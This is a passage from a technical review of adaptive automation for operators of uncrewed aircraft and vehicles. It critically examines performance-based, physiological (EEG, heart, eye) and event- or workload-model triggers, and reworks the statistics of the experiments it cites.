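Calhoun, Ward and Ruff introduced the performance-based trigger in 2011. In the version Miller describes in her thesis, each time the operator finished one of the five kinds of task, the software compared the time taken with an expected range for that task. The range was the average from earlier pilot studies plus or minus 1.5 seconds. A faster time scored −1, a slower time +1, and a time within the range 0.

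The software added these scores to a running total that started at 2. Image analysis went up one level when the total reached 5 and down one level when it reached 0, and after each change the total returned to 2. The software therefore lowered automation after two quick tasks and raised it after three slow ones. Image analysis could not go below the low level, so there the total stayed at 0 until the operator slowed down.

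Under this rule, luck alone can keep changing an operator's level even if their workload stays the same. Suppose an operator at the medium level is equally likely to score −1 or +1 on every task. The total then has a 40 percent chance of reaching 5 before it reaches 0, and the level changes after 6 tasks on average. If half of all tasks fall within the expected range and score 0, a change takes 12 tasks on average, or about two and a half minutes at the pace of Miller's missions.

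According to Miller, the total used as the trigger also depended only on completion times, so a quick count of diamonds lowered the automation whether or not it was correct.

Operators could influence the level of automation by choosing which tasks to work on. A participant in an earlier ALOA experiment reported dealing with warning lights quickly because they were easier than images. According to Miller, many participants admitted neglecting the images in favour of simple tasks that often took one click, although they knew images had the highest priority. A click on a light counted as much as a careful analysis of an image, so the total could suggest that an operator had spare capacity even when the most important work was not done.

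The expected ranges had a flaw of their own, which becomes visible when they stand next to the average times of Miller's 32 participants:

| Task | Expected range | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Red airplane | 6–9 s | 3.8 s |
| Allocation | 6–9 s | 10.9 s |
| Rerouting | 33–36 s | 25.3 s |
| Image analysis | 10–13 s | 12.0 s |
| Warning light | 8–11 s | 11.9 s |

Only the average for image analysis fell within its range, so someone who spotted an airplane usually scored −1 and someone who finished an allocation usually scored +1, regardless of how busy they were. The airplane average leaves out the 13 percent of airplanes that participants missed, but counting each miss as ten seconds raises it only to about 4.6 seconds. Rerouting took about half a minute and its range was only three seconds wide, so few reroutings could score 0. The threshold in the Army experiment had a similar fault.

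### Did it beat automation at a constant level?

The 2011 experiment compared the adaptive scheme with a static condition, in which the level of automation for image analysis never changed. Operators did better on image analysis and on other tasks with the adaptive scheme. They preferred it and felt it reduced their workload.

However, the level of automation rose more often than it fell, which left operators at the higher levels, where complacency is more likely. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that operators performed better at a high level, which made it harder to meet the criteria for lowering it. This seems to conflict with the rule Miller describes, under which better performance lowers the level, but it may make sense if the 2011 version set a stricter standard at higher levels.

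Miller's participants counted diamonds correctly 62 percent of the time at the low level, 72 percent at the medium level and 86 percent at the high level. Their average time was 12.0 seconds at the low level and 12.5 at the high level, so they became more accurate but no faster. A trigger based only on speed would not detect this improvement, so it would not lower the level in response. The accuracy figures also overstate the operators' own contribution, because someone who ignored every image at the high level would have scored 80 percent.

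In 2012 the laboratory made decreases in automation easier to trigger than increases, requiring two fast tasks to lower the level and three slow ones to raise it. Operators then spent more time at the lower levels and still analysed images faster and more accurately than in the static condition. Ruff and Calhoun mention no gains on other tasks, though there had been some in 2011. The laboratory also compared the performance-based trigger with letting operators set the levels themselves, and each method had a small advantage on a different task.

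Ruff and Calhoun do not report the level of automation used for image analysis in the static condition. If it was the low level, the adaptive group had more automation on average, which alone might explain its better scores.

### What happened when the clock changed the level

The number and timing of changes in automation level varied greatly between operators and between missions, which made the researchers doubt their explanation for the gains. A change of level alters what the operator sees and does, so it might regain the attention of someone who has drifted. In that case any change would help, whether or not it came when the operator needed it.

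*Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 24 participants in two groups. For the performance group, the automation level of the image analysis task followed the operator's scores under the 2012 rule. For the clock group, it changed after set amounts of time, about as often as it had in an earlier performance-based experiment. The groups did not differ significantly in performance, but the level changed significantly more often in the performance group.

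The result removes one reason to believe that the earlier gains came from the trigger's timing. If help works because it arrives when the operator is falling behind, the performance group should have done better, but it showed no clear advantage. A designer could therefore argue for changing the automation by the clock, which requires no scoring of the operator. It also makes changes easier to predict, which answers part of Billings and Woods's objection.

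But the experiment was too small to show that the two methods are equally good. With 12 people in each group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In Miller's thesis, which used the same simulator, the standard deviation of image accuracy was 12 percentage points. If the spread was similar here, the trigger would have had to improve accuracy by about 15 points for the experiment to detect the gain reliably. It could easily have missed a gain of five or ten points, which would still be well worth having.

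The extra level changes in the performance group make the result even harder to interpret. Well-timed help may improve performance, but operators may also need a few seconds to reorient after each change. In that case, the time lost to extra changes could have cancelled out the benefit of better timing. If changes instead help by making operators more alert, the performance group should have done better, unless a few changes are enough to get that benefit. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because the groups differed in both how often and why the level changed.

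The experiment also had no group with a constant level of automation, so it can't show whether the clock group and the performance group both gained from the changes, as the attention hypothesis predicts, or whether neither did.

Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked experiment, in which both partners would have the same changes in automation level at the same moments and so spend the same total time at each level.

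If both partners in this design have the same script of images and airplanes, they will be busy at the same times, and help triggered by one will often also suit the other. The experiment would then measure only the benefit of responding to the individual, beyond what a good schedule could achieve. Giving the partners different scripts would avoid this.

It is unclear whether the laboratory ever ran the yoked experiment. It later studied the trigger again in *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation* (Calhoun, Ruff and colleagues, 2021), which compared a version that monitored two kinds of task with one that monitored six and concluded that the choice of levels is important in such schemes. Both versions followed the operator's performance, so the comparison can't show whether following it matters.

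### Weighing tasks by priority

Miller, who had also worked on the clock experiment, addressed the problem of operators who kept their totals low with easy tasks. She gave each task a weight based on its priority to the mission and on how often it occurred:

weight = 2 × priority ÷ number of events per mission, rounded down

The tasks' priorities came from pilots' opinions in earlier studies. Red airplanes had a priority of 45 percent, allocation and rerouting 30 percent together, images 15 percent and warning lights 10 percent. With 17 airplanes per mission, each airplane had a weight of 2 × 45 ÷ 17 = 5.3, rounded down to 5. An allocation or a rerouting had a weight of 6, and an image or a light 1. Each score of −1 or +1 was multiplied by its weight before it entered the total.

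Dividing by the number of events keeps a frequent task from outweighing a more important one. If every event scored −1 or +1, airplanes would account for 44 percent of a mission's points, planning for 31 percent, images for 16 and lights for 9, which is close to the intended priorities. With equal weights, images would account for 41 percent and airplanes for 23.

But the weights let a single event change the level of automation. Miller's weighted total started at 4, and the level changed when it reached 0 or 8. From the starting value, one airplane worth 5 points or one allocation or rerouting worth 6 was enough to cross either limit. Image analysis could go up a level after one missed airplane and come back down after the operator spotted the next one. The misplaced time ranges probably made this worse. An average allocation scored as slow and the average rerouting after it scored as fast,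 so the level could rise and fall within a minute although nothing unusual had happened.

Miller compared the two versions of the trigger in a between-subjects experiment with 32 volunteers, 26 of them military employees and the rest paid participants. Each flew three 15-minute missions with either equal or priority weights. The averages were:

| Measure | Equal weights | Priority weights |
|---|---|---|
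| Images analysed correctly | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| Red airplanes spotted | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Time at the low level, out of 15 minutes | 9.6 min | 11.4 min |
| Time at the high level | 2.7 min | 1.2 min |
| Level changes per mission | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 53.1 | 51.7 |

Of these measures, only the number of level changes differed significantly. The priority weights were supposed to give operators help with the images when they were missing airplanes, so that they had more attention for the airplanes. There is no clear sign that this happened. Miller had expected a more responsive trigger, but not almost twice as many level changes, and she suggested that it might be oversensitive. She proposed a longer scale that started at 8 and had an upper limit of 12. However, a missed airplane would still take the total from 8 to 13 and raise the level at once, and lowering it would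 now take two spotted airplanes. Smaller weights, or ranges that fit the operators' actual times, would be a more direct remedy.

Miller nevertheless considered the priority weights an improvement, mainly because of the participants' impressions. The group with priority weights had more changes in automation but was surprised by them less often, averaging 2.2 against 2.7 on a scale where 2 means "seldom" and 3 means "occasionally". The difference was significant. A change that follows a missed airplane may be easier to understand than one that follows a slow click on a warning light. But the participants' questionnaires after each mission yielded 12 measures, and with 12 independent comparisons there is a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive. Participants with priority weights were also somewhat more likely to say that the level matched their performance, but this difference was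 well within the range of chance.

The other significant difference was in how often operators had the software replan the routes, 6.7 times per mission with equal weights and 6.1 with priority weights. Miller interprets fewer replans as a sign of greater trust in the routing aid, although she reverses the two groups in one passage. The group with priority weights may instead have wasted less effort. Each mission required five reroutings, and the aid made a mistake in one of them, which the operator had to correct by replanning. An operator who caught the mistake and otherwise accepted the routes would replan six times, very close to that group's average.

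Participants in both groups complained that the trigger reacted too late. They wanted more automation when a batch of images was on its way, before their performance dropped. Miller noted that counting the images in the queue might have been a more responsive trigger than her weights. She also noted that such a trigger could hand over too much work too early, and recommended combining the number of waiting tasks with each operator's performance limits.

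## Triggers read from the operator's brain, heart and eyes

The Air Force trigger based on task times could react only after an operator had slowed down, but the operators wanted help sooner. Recordings from the brain, heart and eyes provide a signal every second, even while the operator is only looking at a screen. Software can use these signals to estimate operator functional state, which is the person's capacity to do the task at that moment.

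Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the Air Force Research Laboratory tested such a trigger in 2007, in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*. Ten operators each supervised four simulated attack aircraft. On difficult missions without aid, they released their weapons in time in about 30 percent of attacks. When a physiological trigger tuned to the individual operator switched an aid on and off, they did so in about 80 percent. Aid given at random times helped much less. The gain from the tuned trigger was larger than any in the Army and Air Force experiments described so far, but it is uncertain whether the recordings detected overload or only the kind of work the operator was doing.

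### Marking targets against a deadline

Russell's doctoral dissertation, *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (2005), describes in detail the task used in an earlier version of the experiment. Each aircraft flew a planned route to attack enemy air defences and took a radar image at a set point along the way. The operator then had to download the image, mark six targets on it, and switch on, arm and clear the weapons before the aircraft reached its release point. If the operator missed a step, the attack failed wholly or in part. The aircraft reached their release points at different times, so the operator also had to plan which image to work on first.

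Easy images contained six targets of a single type, which the operator could mark on sight. Difficult images contained three types of target, each with a different priority, among trees and decoys, and sometimes had more than six real targets. An image might show three targets of the highest priority, three of the next, two of the lowest and eight decoys. The operator had to search the whole image, remember where the important targets were, and then go back and mark them.

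Meanwhile, a message might report a generator fault on one aircraft, but the operator had to wait for a second message before choosing the repair from a menu. In the difficult version, faults on all four aircraft appeared about ten seconds apart, and the operator had to remember them all.

### From electrodes to a decision every second

Five scalp electrodes recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the weak voltages that brain activity produces. Other electrodes recorded the heartbeat and the vertical and horizontal movements of the eyes. Software removed the traces of blinks and eye movements from the EEG and split each of the five EEG channels and two eye channels into five frequency bands, from delta (up to about 3 cycles per second) to gamma (31 to 42). The signal strength in each band of each channel was one feature, for a total of 35. The time between heartbeats and the time between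 blinks brought the total to 37. Russell's dissertation used a 38th feature, an index of arousal derived from the heart rhythm.

Wilson and Russell computed the features over a ten-second window that moved forward one second at a time. The window's length is a compromise between accuracy and speed of response. In the earlier work, Russell tried windows of 1 to 20 seconds and found that those of five seconds or more gave better classifications. But five seconds after the operator's state changes, half the data in a ten-second window still comes from the old state.

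An artificial neural network turned the features into a decision. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs p₁, p₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + b

output = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

The outputs of one layer of units are the inputs to the next. In Russell's version the last layer had two units, one for low workload and one for high. To find the weights, he had each operator fly five training missions, three difficult and two easy, and labelled every stretch of each mission as low or high workload. A training procedure then adjusted the weights until the network's outputs matched the labels. Russell trained a separate network for each operator, as he and Wilson did in the 2007 study.

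During missions, the 2007 networks correctly classified about 80 percent of the difficult periods and 90 percent of the easy ones. Russell's 2005 networks classified only 69.5 percent correctly overall, although they had reached about 96 percent on test samples. Russell had drawn those samples at random from the same missions as the training samples, and neighbouring five-second windows shared four seconds of data, so most test samples must have had near-copies in the training set. This probably explains much of the drop, and it is a reason to distrust any accuracy figure that does not come from a new mission.

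The dissertation also addresses a longstanding concern that a measure may detect overload without identifying which kind of work is causing it. Six operators did the radar task and the fault task separately, and the networks identified from the recordings which task an operator was doing 91 percent of the time. They distinguished the easy fault task from the difficult one only 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Searching an image and reading messages involve different eye movements, so the 91 percent result may reflect eye movements more than brain activity.

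### What those accuracies mean over an hour

Suppose an operator is overloaded for 15 minutes of an hour and the network is as accurate as in the 2007 experiment. The aid is on for 0.8 × 15 = 12 of the overloaded minutes and 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 of the calm ones, or 16.5 minutes in total. About 73 percent of that time is during overload. The operator has no aid for the other three overloaded minutes.

The share of unnecessary help grows as overload becomes rarer. If operators are overloaded 3 percent of the time, as in the hard DARPA swarm exercise, that is 1.8 minutes in an hour. The same network would give help during about 1.4 of those minutes and about 5.8 of the other minutes, so four-fifths of the help would be unnecessary.

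How much this matters depends on the aid. An extra list on the screen does little harm when the operator is not busy, but slowing an attack aircraft unnecessarily may expose it to enemy fire for longer.

### Slower aircraft and a list of faults

The 2007 aid did both of those things. While the network's output was "difficult", the aircraft the operator was working on flew at half speed, and a list of pending faults appeared so the operator did not have to remember them. Russell's earlier aid only slowed the aircraft, by a quarter, and did nothing for the fault task. Operators in that study chose the right repair only 31 to 42 percent of the time, whatever the aid. Russell concluded that an aid has to suit the task it is meant to help.

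Halving an aircraft's speed doubles the time it takes to reach its release point, so an operator who would have had 60 seconds to finish marking and arming has 120. Because the deadline was a point on the route, this aid was almost certain to produce at least some increase in on-time releases. Comparing it with aid given at random times helps to show how much of the gain came from the extra time itself and how much from giving it at the right moments.

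| Difficult missions | No aid | Aid at random times | Aid triggered by physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons released in time, Wilson and Russell 2007 | about 30% | 12.5 to 17.5 points above no aid | about 80% |
| Weapons released in time, Russell 2005 | 75% (36 of 48) | 75% (18 of 24) | 92% (22 of 24) |
| Targets marked correctly, Russell 2005 | 68% | 67% | 88% |

In the 2007 study, randomly timed aid produced 12.5 to 17.5 points of the 50-point gain, and the other 32.5 to 37.5 points depended on timing. These figures are based on a small number of attacks. If each operator flew one mission per condition, there were 40 weapon releases in each condition, and adaptive aid raised the number completed from about 12 to about 32. Random aid added five to seven.

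Wilson and Russell call the gain a 50 percent improvement, but it is 50 percentage points, from 30 to 80 percent. The relative gain is about 167 percent, and the number of missed releases fell by about 71 percent. Russell's earlier headline figure of 67 percent is the relative fall in missed releases, from 25 to 8 percent. Comparing the two studies as "50 percent" and "67 percent" would wrongly suggest that the earlier aid worked better.

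The 80 percent figure applies to aid tuned to the individual. Wilson and Russell set the task's difficulty for each operator and also tried a level based on the group's average. Aid helped more with the individual setting. The dissertation suggests a reason, since one of its six operators hit every target with or without help, leaving nothing for an aid to improve. Russell recommended raising the difficulty for each person until their performance broke down, and the 2007 experiment partly did this.

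Tuning makes the result harder to carry over to real missions, because an enemy won't adjust the pace of events to the operator's limit. The figure describes what aid can do for an operator at that limit, and a fleet planner would also need to know how often operators reach it.

High performers did worst with random aid, completing 15 percent of their releases. If five of the ten operators counted as high performers, that would be 3 releases out of 20. Help at the wrong moment may have disrupted operators who had already planned the order of their attacks, because slowing one aircraft changes which deadline comes first. With so few releases, the result could also be chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that false alarms are harmless.

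### How much the random condition shows

Random aiding tests whether the timing of help matters. If help is good at any time, the designer should leave it on and do without sensors. Russell gave each operator the same number and length of aided periods as in the mission with physiologically triggered aid, but at random times in another mission. An operator who had received two 15-second periods of help, one of 30 seconds and three of 10 seconds received the same six at different times. The total amount of help was therefore equal. The Army experiment had not ensured this by design, and the Air Force experiments with a constant level had not attempted it.

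His operators did no better with random aid than with none, and they rated their workload lower only when the aid followed the network. He took this as proof that aid must come at the right time. But his statistics overstate the case for the most important measure, missed releases. He reports a test statistic of 4.61 for the difference between no aid and physiological aid, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. The formula he prints gives about 1.15 when applied to his counts, and chance alone often produces values of that size. An exact test of 12 failures in 48 against 2 in 24 gives about a 12 percent probability of a difference this large if the aid did nothing. One more miss in the aided missions would have cut the reduction from 67 to 50 percent, so his margin of plus or minus 3 points is far too narrow. The gain in targets marked is larger, but it comes from the same six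 people.

An older experiment gives better evidence that timing matters. Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, assigned 36 people to three groups for a computer tracking task. In the first group, the task switched between manual and automatic according to the participant's own EEG. Each person in the second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, and the third group got a random sequence. People whose own EEG controlled the switching tracked more accurately and rated their workload lower than either of the other groups.

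This is the yoked comparison that Ruff and colleagues called for in 2013 to test the performance trigger, and here it favoured timing the switches to the participant's own EEG. The number of switches cannot explain the advantage, because the yoked participants had the same number at the same moments. But tracking is one continuous task, with no vehicles to supervise and no target to choose. Prinzel also found the advantage with feedback arranged to counteract changes in the participant's engagement, so it doesn't extend to every scheme that uses an EEG.

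### Overload, or just a difficult image?

Wilson and Russell trained their networks on periods of easy and difficult work. The experimenters labeled these periods according to the mission's design, not according to whether an operator was failing to cope. In the dissertation, "high workload" meant that a difficult radar image was open, and "low workload" covered easy images and the cruise between images. A network trained this way will use any difference between those periods in the recordings, whether or not it is related to overload.

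Some of the EEG signal may not come from the brain. The features that contributed most to Russell's classifications were mainly EEG power in the two highest frequency bands, from electrodes near the edge of the scalp, and he acknowledged that these might reflect muscle activity. Frowning at a cluttered image would produce such a signal, as would moving the eyes or head more while searching. These signals can still be useful to a trigger, but they show effort or movement and would also appear in an operator who was working hard and coping well.

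For the operator who hit every target, the network classified only 13 percent of the difficult periods as high workload. The other 87 percent were errors by the experimenters' labels, but those classifications may well have been right, since an operator who never misses a target has no obvious need for help. This suggests that the recordings reflected something about the person as well as what was on the screen. It also means that accuracy against task labels is a poor measure of how well a trigger detects overload.

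The labels were also too coarse because they stayed the same from the first difficult image to the last, while overload built up over the mission. Russell plotted one of the most useful EEG signals during a difficult mission, and it rose only about halfway through the second radar image. The missed releases came with the third and fourth images, because operators fell behind and then had to catch up.

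A simpler trigger, which needs no electrodes, would slow an aircraft whenever the operator opens its radar image. Neither study compared physiological aid with this rule, so neither shows that the recordings add anything to it. The comparison with random aid can't replace that test, because many of the random periods fell during the cruise, when extra time was of little use. Physiological aid could have beaten random aid simply by arriving while an image was open. The gain Wilson and Russell found is therefore stronger evidence for well-timed help than for reading the brain to time it.

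With aid, operators in the 2007 study finished more attacks but did not choose their targets any better. Operators in Russell's earlier study had marked more targets correctly, largely because they had time to place more marks, an average of 5.8 per difficult image with physiological aid against 4.9 without. Wilson and Russell also did not measure situation awareness. An operator with more time for one image might use some of it to look at the other aircraft, or might become more absorbed in the image and notice less. The release figures are consistent with either.

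An aircraft flying at half speed also spends longer within range of the defences it is attacking, and it may arrive after the other aircraft that depend on it. The simulation had no penalty for either effect. A commander would have to weigh the attacks saved against the aircraft put at risk, and the experiment measured only the attacks saved.

### When successful help switches itself off

A trigger that follows the operator's state can turn the aid off because the aid is working, a problem that a schedule doesn't have. The better the aid works, the sooner this happens. Suppose the operator is overloaded, so the aircraft slows and the operator catches up a little. The recordings now look calmer, so the network's output changes to "easy" and the aircraft speeds up again. The image is still unfinished and the deadline is close again, so workload rises and the aircraft slows once more.

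Network errors add to the switching. Russell saw the output flip between high and low during difficult images, while it stayed fairly steady during the cruise. If a network is right 80 percent of the time and its errors are independent from one second to the next, its output will change about 19 times in a minute of continuous overload. The real number should be lower, because successive windows contain mostly the same data and errors therefore come in runs. Even a few reversals per attack would make the aircraft's arrival time hard to predict and would make the fault list repeatedly appear and vanish.

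Smoothing is one remedy. If the aid follows the majority of the last five decisions, and errors are independent, accuracy rises from 80 to 94 percent. With ten-second windows that move by one second, successive decisions share nine-tenths of their data, so the gain would be much smaller. Smoothing also adds a delay to that of the window, because the majority changes two seconds after the first correct decision at the earliest. It removes brief flicker but not the underlying loop, because an operator whose workload has really dropped will still show the drop, however long the averaging period.

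A minimum duration deals with that loop better. If the aid stays on for at least 30 seconds, for example, the operator has time to get something done. But each false alarm then also lasts at least 30 seconds. Suppose the 4.5 minutes of unneeded aid in the earlier example came in five-second bursts. Stretching each of those 54 bursts to 30 seconds could produce up to 27 minutes of unneeded aid in 45 calm minutes. A minimum duration therefore needs a trigger that rarely fires by mistake, or a rule that the trigger must detect overload for several seconds before the aid starts.

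Wilson and Russell also tried leaving the aid on until the operator had released the aircraft's weapons. This was not significantly worse than switching it second by second, though a test with ten operators could have missed a moderate difference. There are good reasons to expect the simpler scheme to do about as well. The aid switches on once and off once, and it switches off in response to the operator's own action. The operator also gets more time. An aircraft 60 seconds from release at full speed takes 120 seconds if the aid keeps it at half speed throughout, but 100 seconds if the aid is on for only 80 percent of the time.

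Holding the aid until the subtask ends looks like the best of these remedies for separate tasks such as an attack or a route change, because aid triggered by a false alarm then lasts no longer than the subtask. Watching a map has no such end point, so a designer would have to use smoothing and a minimum duration instead. Holding the aid also prolongs the aircraft's slow flight, which brings back the tactical disadvantage.

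### Three days with the same system

Most of these experiments tested people soon after they had learned the task and the aid. Operators may need longer to get used to help that turns on and off with their state, and the software may need longer to fit the operator. Christensen and Estepp (2013), in *Coadaptive Aiding and Automation Enhance Operator Performance*, aimed to let operator and software adjust to each other, an approach they called coadaptive aiding.

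Participants controlled several remotely piloted aircraft in a simulation on three days within one week. In one condition, physiological signals triggered automation and visual cues. In another, the operator chose when to turn on the same aids, and in a third they stayed off. The share of targets that operators engaged successfully did not differ significantly between conditions on the first two days, but on the third day it was highest with the physiological trigger.

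If this holds, a single session can underestimate a physiological trigger. On the first two days, the automation brought no significant gain over having none, no matter who or what switched it on. Wilson and Russell, by contrast, found a large gain, although their operators also practised and the aid was different.

The explanation is less certain than the title suggests. The operators may have learned to work with changes they did not control, the software may have improved as it gathered more data from each person, or both. A test could keep the software fixed for one group while its operators kept practising. If that group also did better on the third day, the operators' own learning would be enough to explain the advantage. An advantage on one day out of three may also be chance, so it would be useful to see whether it persists into a second week.

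### DARPA's combat-aircraft console

While the Air Force researchers refined their trigger, DARPA paid for a much larger effort called Augmented Cognition. Its first phase, in 2002, tested 20 measures of mental state from 11 research groups. In the second, four companies built complete systems that detected overload and responded to it. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006) reports the results. Boeing, working with the Air Force Research Laboratory and others, built a console for one operator of uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator had to match up to twelve aircraft with targets, mark radar images and repair faults.

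The aids changed only the operator's console. A fog layer faded map details so that aircraft and targets stood out. Short sounds accompanied events, such as a camera click when an aircraft captured a radar image. A coloured marker showed how urgent each group of four aircraft was, and a red square marked the next recommended action. A neural network analysed EEG, heart and pupil signals, but the aids came on only if the mission also looked busy, for example because a backlog of attacks was developing.

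Morrison and colleagues report that operators put 241 percent more bombs on target with the aids available, and describe this as an increase of "nearly two and a half times". A 241 percent increase would be about 3.4 times the original number, while two and a half times the original would be an increase of about 150 percent, so the size of the improvement is unclear. *The Cognitive Cockpit* (Kollmorgen, Schmorrow and colleagues, 2005), a paper by DARPA staff and contractors, called the same figure a 241 percent increase in "executive function", the mental ability to plan and to switch between tasks, although Boeing had counted bombs on target.

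The evidence for the number is thin, because it comes from three participants and a subset of the data from a series of experiments. The statistical test treated six pairs of scores as independent, although at least one participant must have contributed more than one pair. With one pair per person, even a perfect result would have a one in eight chance of arising by luck.

Boeing also compared the aids only with no aids. It did not test triggering them at random or leaving the fog, sounds and markers on throughout. A clearer map and a pointer to the next action could help at any time, even without sensors. Morrison and colleagues call the phase "an unqualified success", but concede that in several cases across the programme it was unclear whether the gains came from intervening at the right moment or from better automation and displays.

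Boeing's reported accuracy of 92 percent has a related weakness. Its researchers checked the network against the operator's pending tasks. A console that can count those tasks accurately enough for this check could also use the count as a trigger, and Boeing's console already did so in part.

### Fitting the trigger to the person, and refitting it

Teams in the DARPA programme needed about an hour to fit the sensors for each test session. Calibrating the software took another 10 to 45 minutes per test run, and sometimes they had to calibrate several measures separately. Morrison and colleagues concluded that systems in the field would need calibration before every use. That might be acceptable at the start of an eight-hour shift, but not when an operator takes over a console during an attack.

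The teams also noticed that the useful EEG frequencies seemed to shift after sessions of 40 minutes to 3 hours, so the filters or networks might need recalibrating. Morrison and colleagues described this as anecdotal and had no explanation for it. Boeing's list of unsolved problems includes training that took too long and might have to happen "every few hours". A system that retrains during a mission needs new examples of low and high workload, labelled by someone or something, and these cannot be produced on demand in combat.

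Networks did not transfer well between people. Teams that used fixed frequency bands found that about one person in five had relevant brain activity that fell outside those bands. Teams that used general filters, or accidentally used filters fitted to somebody else, consistently got poorer results. This supports Wilson and Russell's decision to train a network for each operator, and it means a replacement operator can't simply take over a system fitted to someone else. In the dissertation, a single operator needed about 24 hours of training and 4 hours of data collection, most of it to learn the task to a stable standard.

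A measure that worked for one job did not always work for another. Some of the sensors that had looked strongest in the first phase of the DARPA programme did poorly in the second, and some weak ones did well. Teams that combined whatever signals they had in a neural network got better performance but could no longer tell which aspect of mental activity had triggered the aid. In walking soldiers and drivers of moving vehicles, muscle signals masked those from the brain. Seated operators are an easier case, although Russell suspected muscle activity there too.

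When he added pupil size, skin conductance and the activity of muscles above the eyebrow to his original signals, accuracy rose by only about two percentage points on average, so adding sensors is not an obvious solution. But pupil size was among the four most useful features in every classification he tried, and a camera can measure it without touching the operator. He did not test a trigger that used eye measures alone. Such a trigger would avoid the cap and much of the fitting time, so it might be easier to put into service even if it were somewhat less accurate.

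## Triggers set by mission events, workload models and combined signals

Physiological triggers need sensors and a classifier fitted to each operator. Triggers based on mission events or on a model of the operator's workload need neither, and they can act earlier than triggers that depend on signs of strain. But they don't detect the operator's actual state, so some designers combine them with measurements of the operator.

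### Rules written before the mission

In the 1992 Navy report on fighter cockpits, Parasuraman and colleagues gave an attack as an example of an event trigger. When the pilot starts a "pop-up" weapon delivery, flying in low and then climbing to aim, the system takes over all of the aircraft's defensive measures. If the flight includes no such attack, the pilot keeps control of them.

The method goes back to Barnes and Grossman, who described three kinds of rule in 1985:

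- Emergency logic: the system acts without the pilot, for example when it detects a missile within a critical range.
- Executive logic: the system carries out all the preparatory steps, and the pilot makes the final decision.
- Automated display logic: the system takes over the displays that don't matter for the event, so that the pilot can concentrate on the ones that do.

Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, already used a simple form of event-triggered automation. The ship's commander chose a small set of rules to suit the situation. In one mode, the system prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft came within a specified range, and a person pressed the fire button. In another, for attacks that left too little time for a person to react, the defences worked without human intervention.

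Operators can learn event rules before the mission, which partly answers Billings and Woods's objection that self-adjusting automation is hard to predict. Event rules also take effect almost immediately, because they don't require collecting scores or averaging a signal over several seconds.

Event triggers require someone to foresee the event, define it precisely enough for software to detect, and decide what should happen next. Rules can also interact. Suppose that one rule reroutes an aircraft when a threat area appears, and another requests a later strike time when an aircraft is running late. If the detour made the aircraft late, the second rule would then move a strike that the operator had timed to coincide with another. Ten rules can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty rules in 190. The designers of Aegis kept its rule base small so that planners could understand the consequences.

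Event rules also don't account for how well the operator is coping, so an operator with time to spare gets the same help as one who is already behind. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that the display rule assumes the event will always push the pilot's workload past its limit.

The opposite error may matter more with several vehicles, because ordinary tasks that coincide can overload an operator even when none of them is on the list of events. A rule could count tasks instead, for example by starting the automation when three vehicles are waiting, much as Miller suggested counting the images in the queue. But a count treats three simple requests the same as three difficult ones.

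### Adding up the operator's tasks

A workload model gives each task its own weight. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes the Army's main software for this, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT). The designer breaks a mission into tasks and enters who does each one, in what order, and how long it takes. The simulation draws the durations at random from a distribution because people vary.

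The designer also rates how much each task demands of the operator's vision, hearing, thinking and movement, on scales from 0 to 7. When tasks overlap, the software adds their ratings on each scale. Two tasks with visual ratings of 4.1 and 3.2 therefore produce a visual load of 7.3 while they overlap.

In 2005, Army modellers used IMPRINT to decide which of three crew members in a future tank should also control a ground robot, and judged the gunner the most practical choice. *Human Performance Modeling and Decision Analysis in a Concept Crew Workstation* describes a similar model, built to find when operators would be overloaded while controlling several experimental ground vehicles in addition to their ordinary command work.

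The example in the table is based on Joyner (2006), in which participants did a tank gunner's job while also operating a ground vehicle. In one condition, operating the vehicle meant only monitoring its video. The table adds a radio message to that condition and rates the three tasks on the revised scale that Mitchell prints for IMPRINT's more detailed option. The values come from that scale, but matching them to these tasks is a judgement made for the example.

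| Task | Vision | Hearing | Thinking | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for threats around the tank | 6.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 12.3 |
| Watch the ground vehicle's video | 6.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Listen to a radio message | 0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0 | 11.3 |
| All three at once | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 33.3 |

The detailed option then adds penalties for tasks that interfere with each other. For two tasks that compete, the penalty is

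conflict value × (rating of the first task + rating of the second)

The conflict value runs from 0 for no conflict to 1 for complete conflict. The gunner can't look at the surroundings and the video at the same time, so the two visual tasks should have a high conflict value. At 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (6.0 + 6.0) = 6.0, and the total rises to 39.3. At 0.6, the penalty is 7.2 and the total is 40.5.

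Mitchell uses 40 as an example of a threshold above which an operator counts as overloaded in the model. A difference of 0.1 in one estimate would therefore determine whether this gunner gets help. A full calculation would also include other conflicts, such as those between the thinking that each task requires. The software has default values based on research into people doing two tasks at once, but designers can enter their own.

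To turn the model into a trigger, a designer would find the workload peak in the simulation and schedule automation for that moment, such as software that watches the video during the radio message. Mitchell describes using the model earlier, before the equipment is built. If the simulated workload has a peak, the designer can automate a task, simplify it or give it to a less busy crew member.

A schedule depends on the mission keeping to its predicted times. If the radio message comes two minutes late, the automation may have ended before the gunner needs it. A live version would avoid this by recalculating the workload total whenever a task starts or ends. It could also look ahead to events with known times, such as strike windows, and start the automation before workload rises, as participants in Miller's experiment had asked.

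### What the totals leave out

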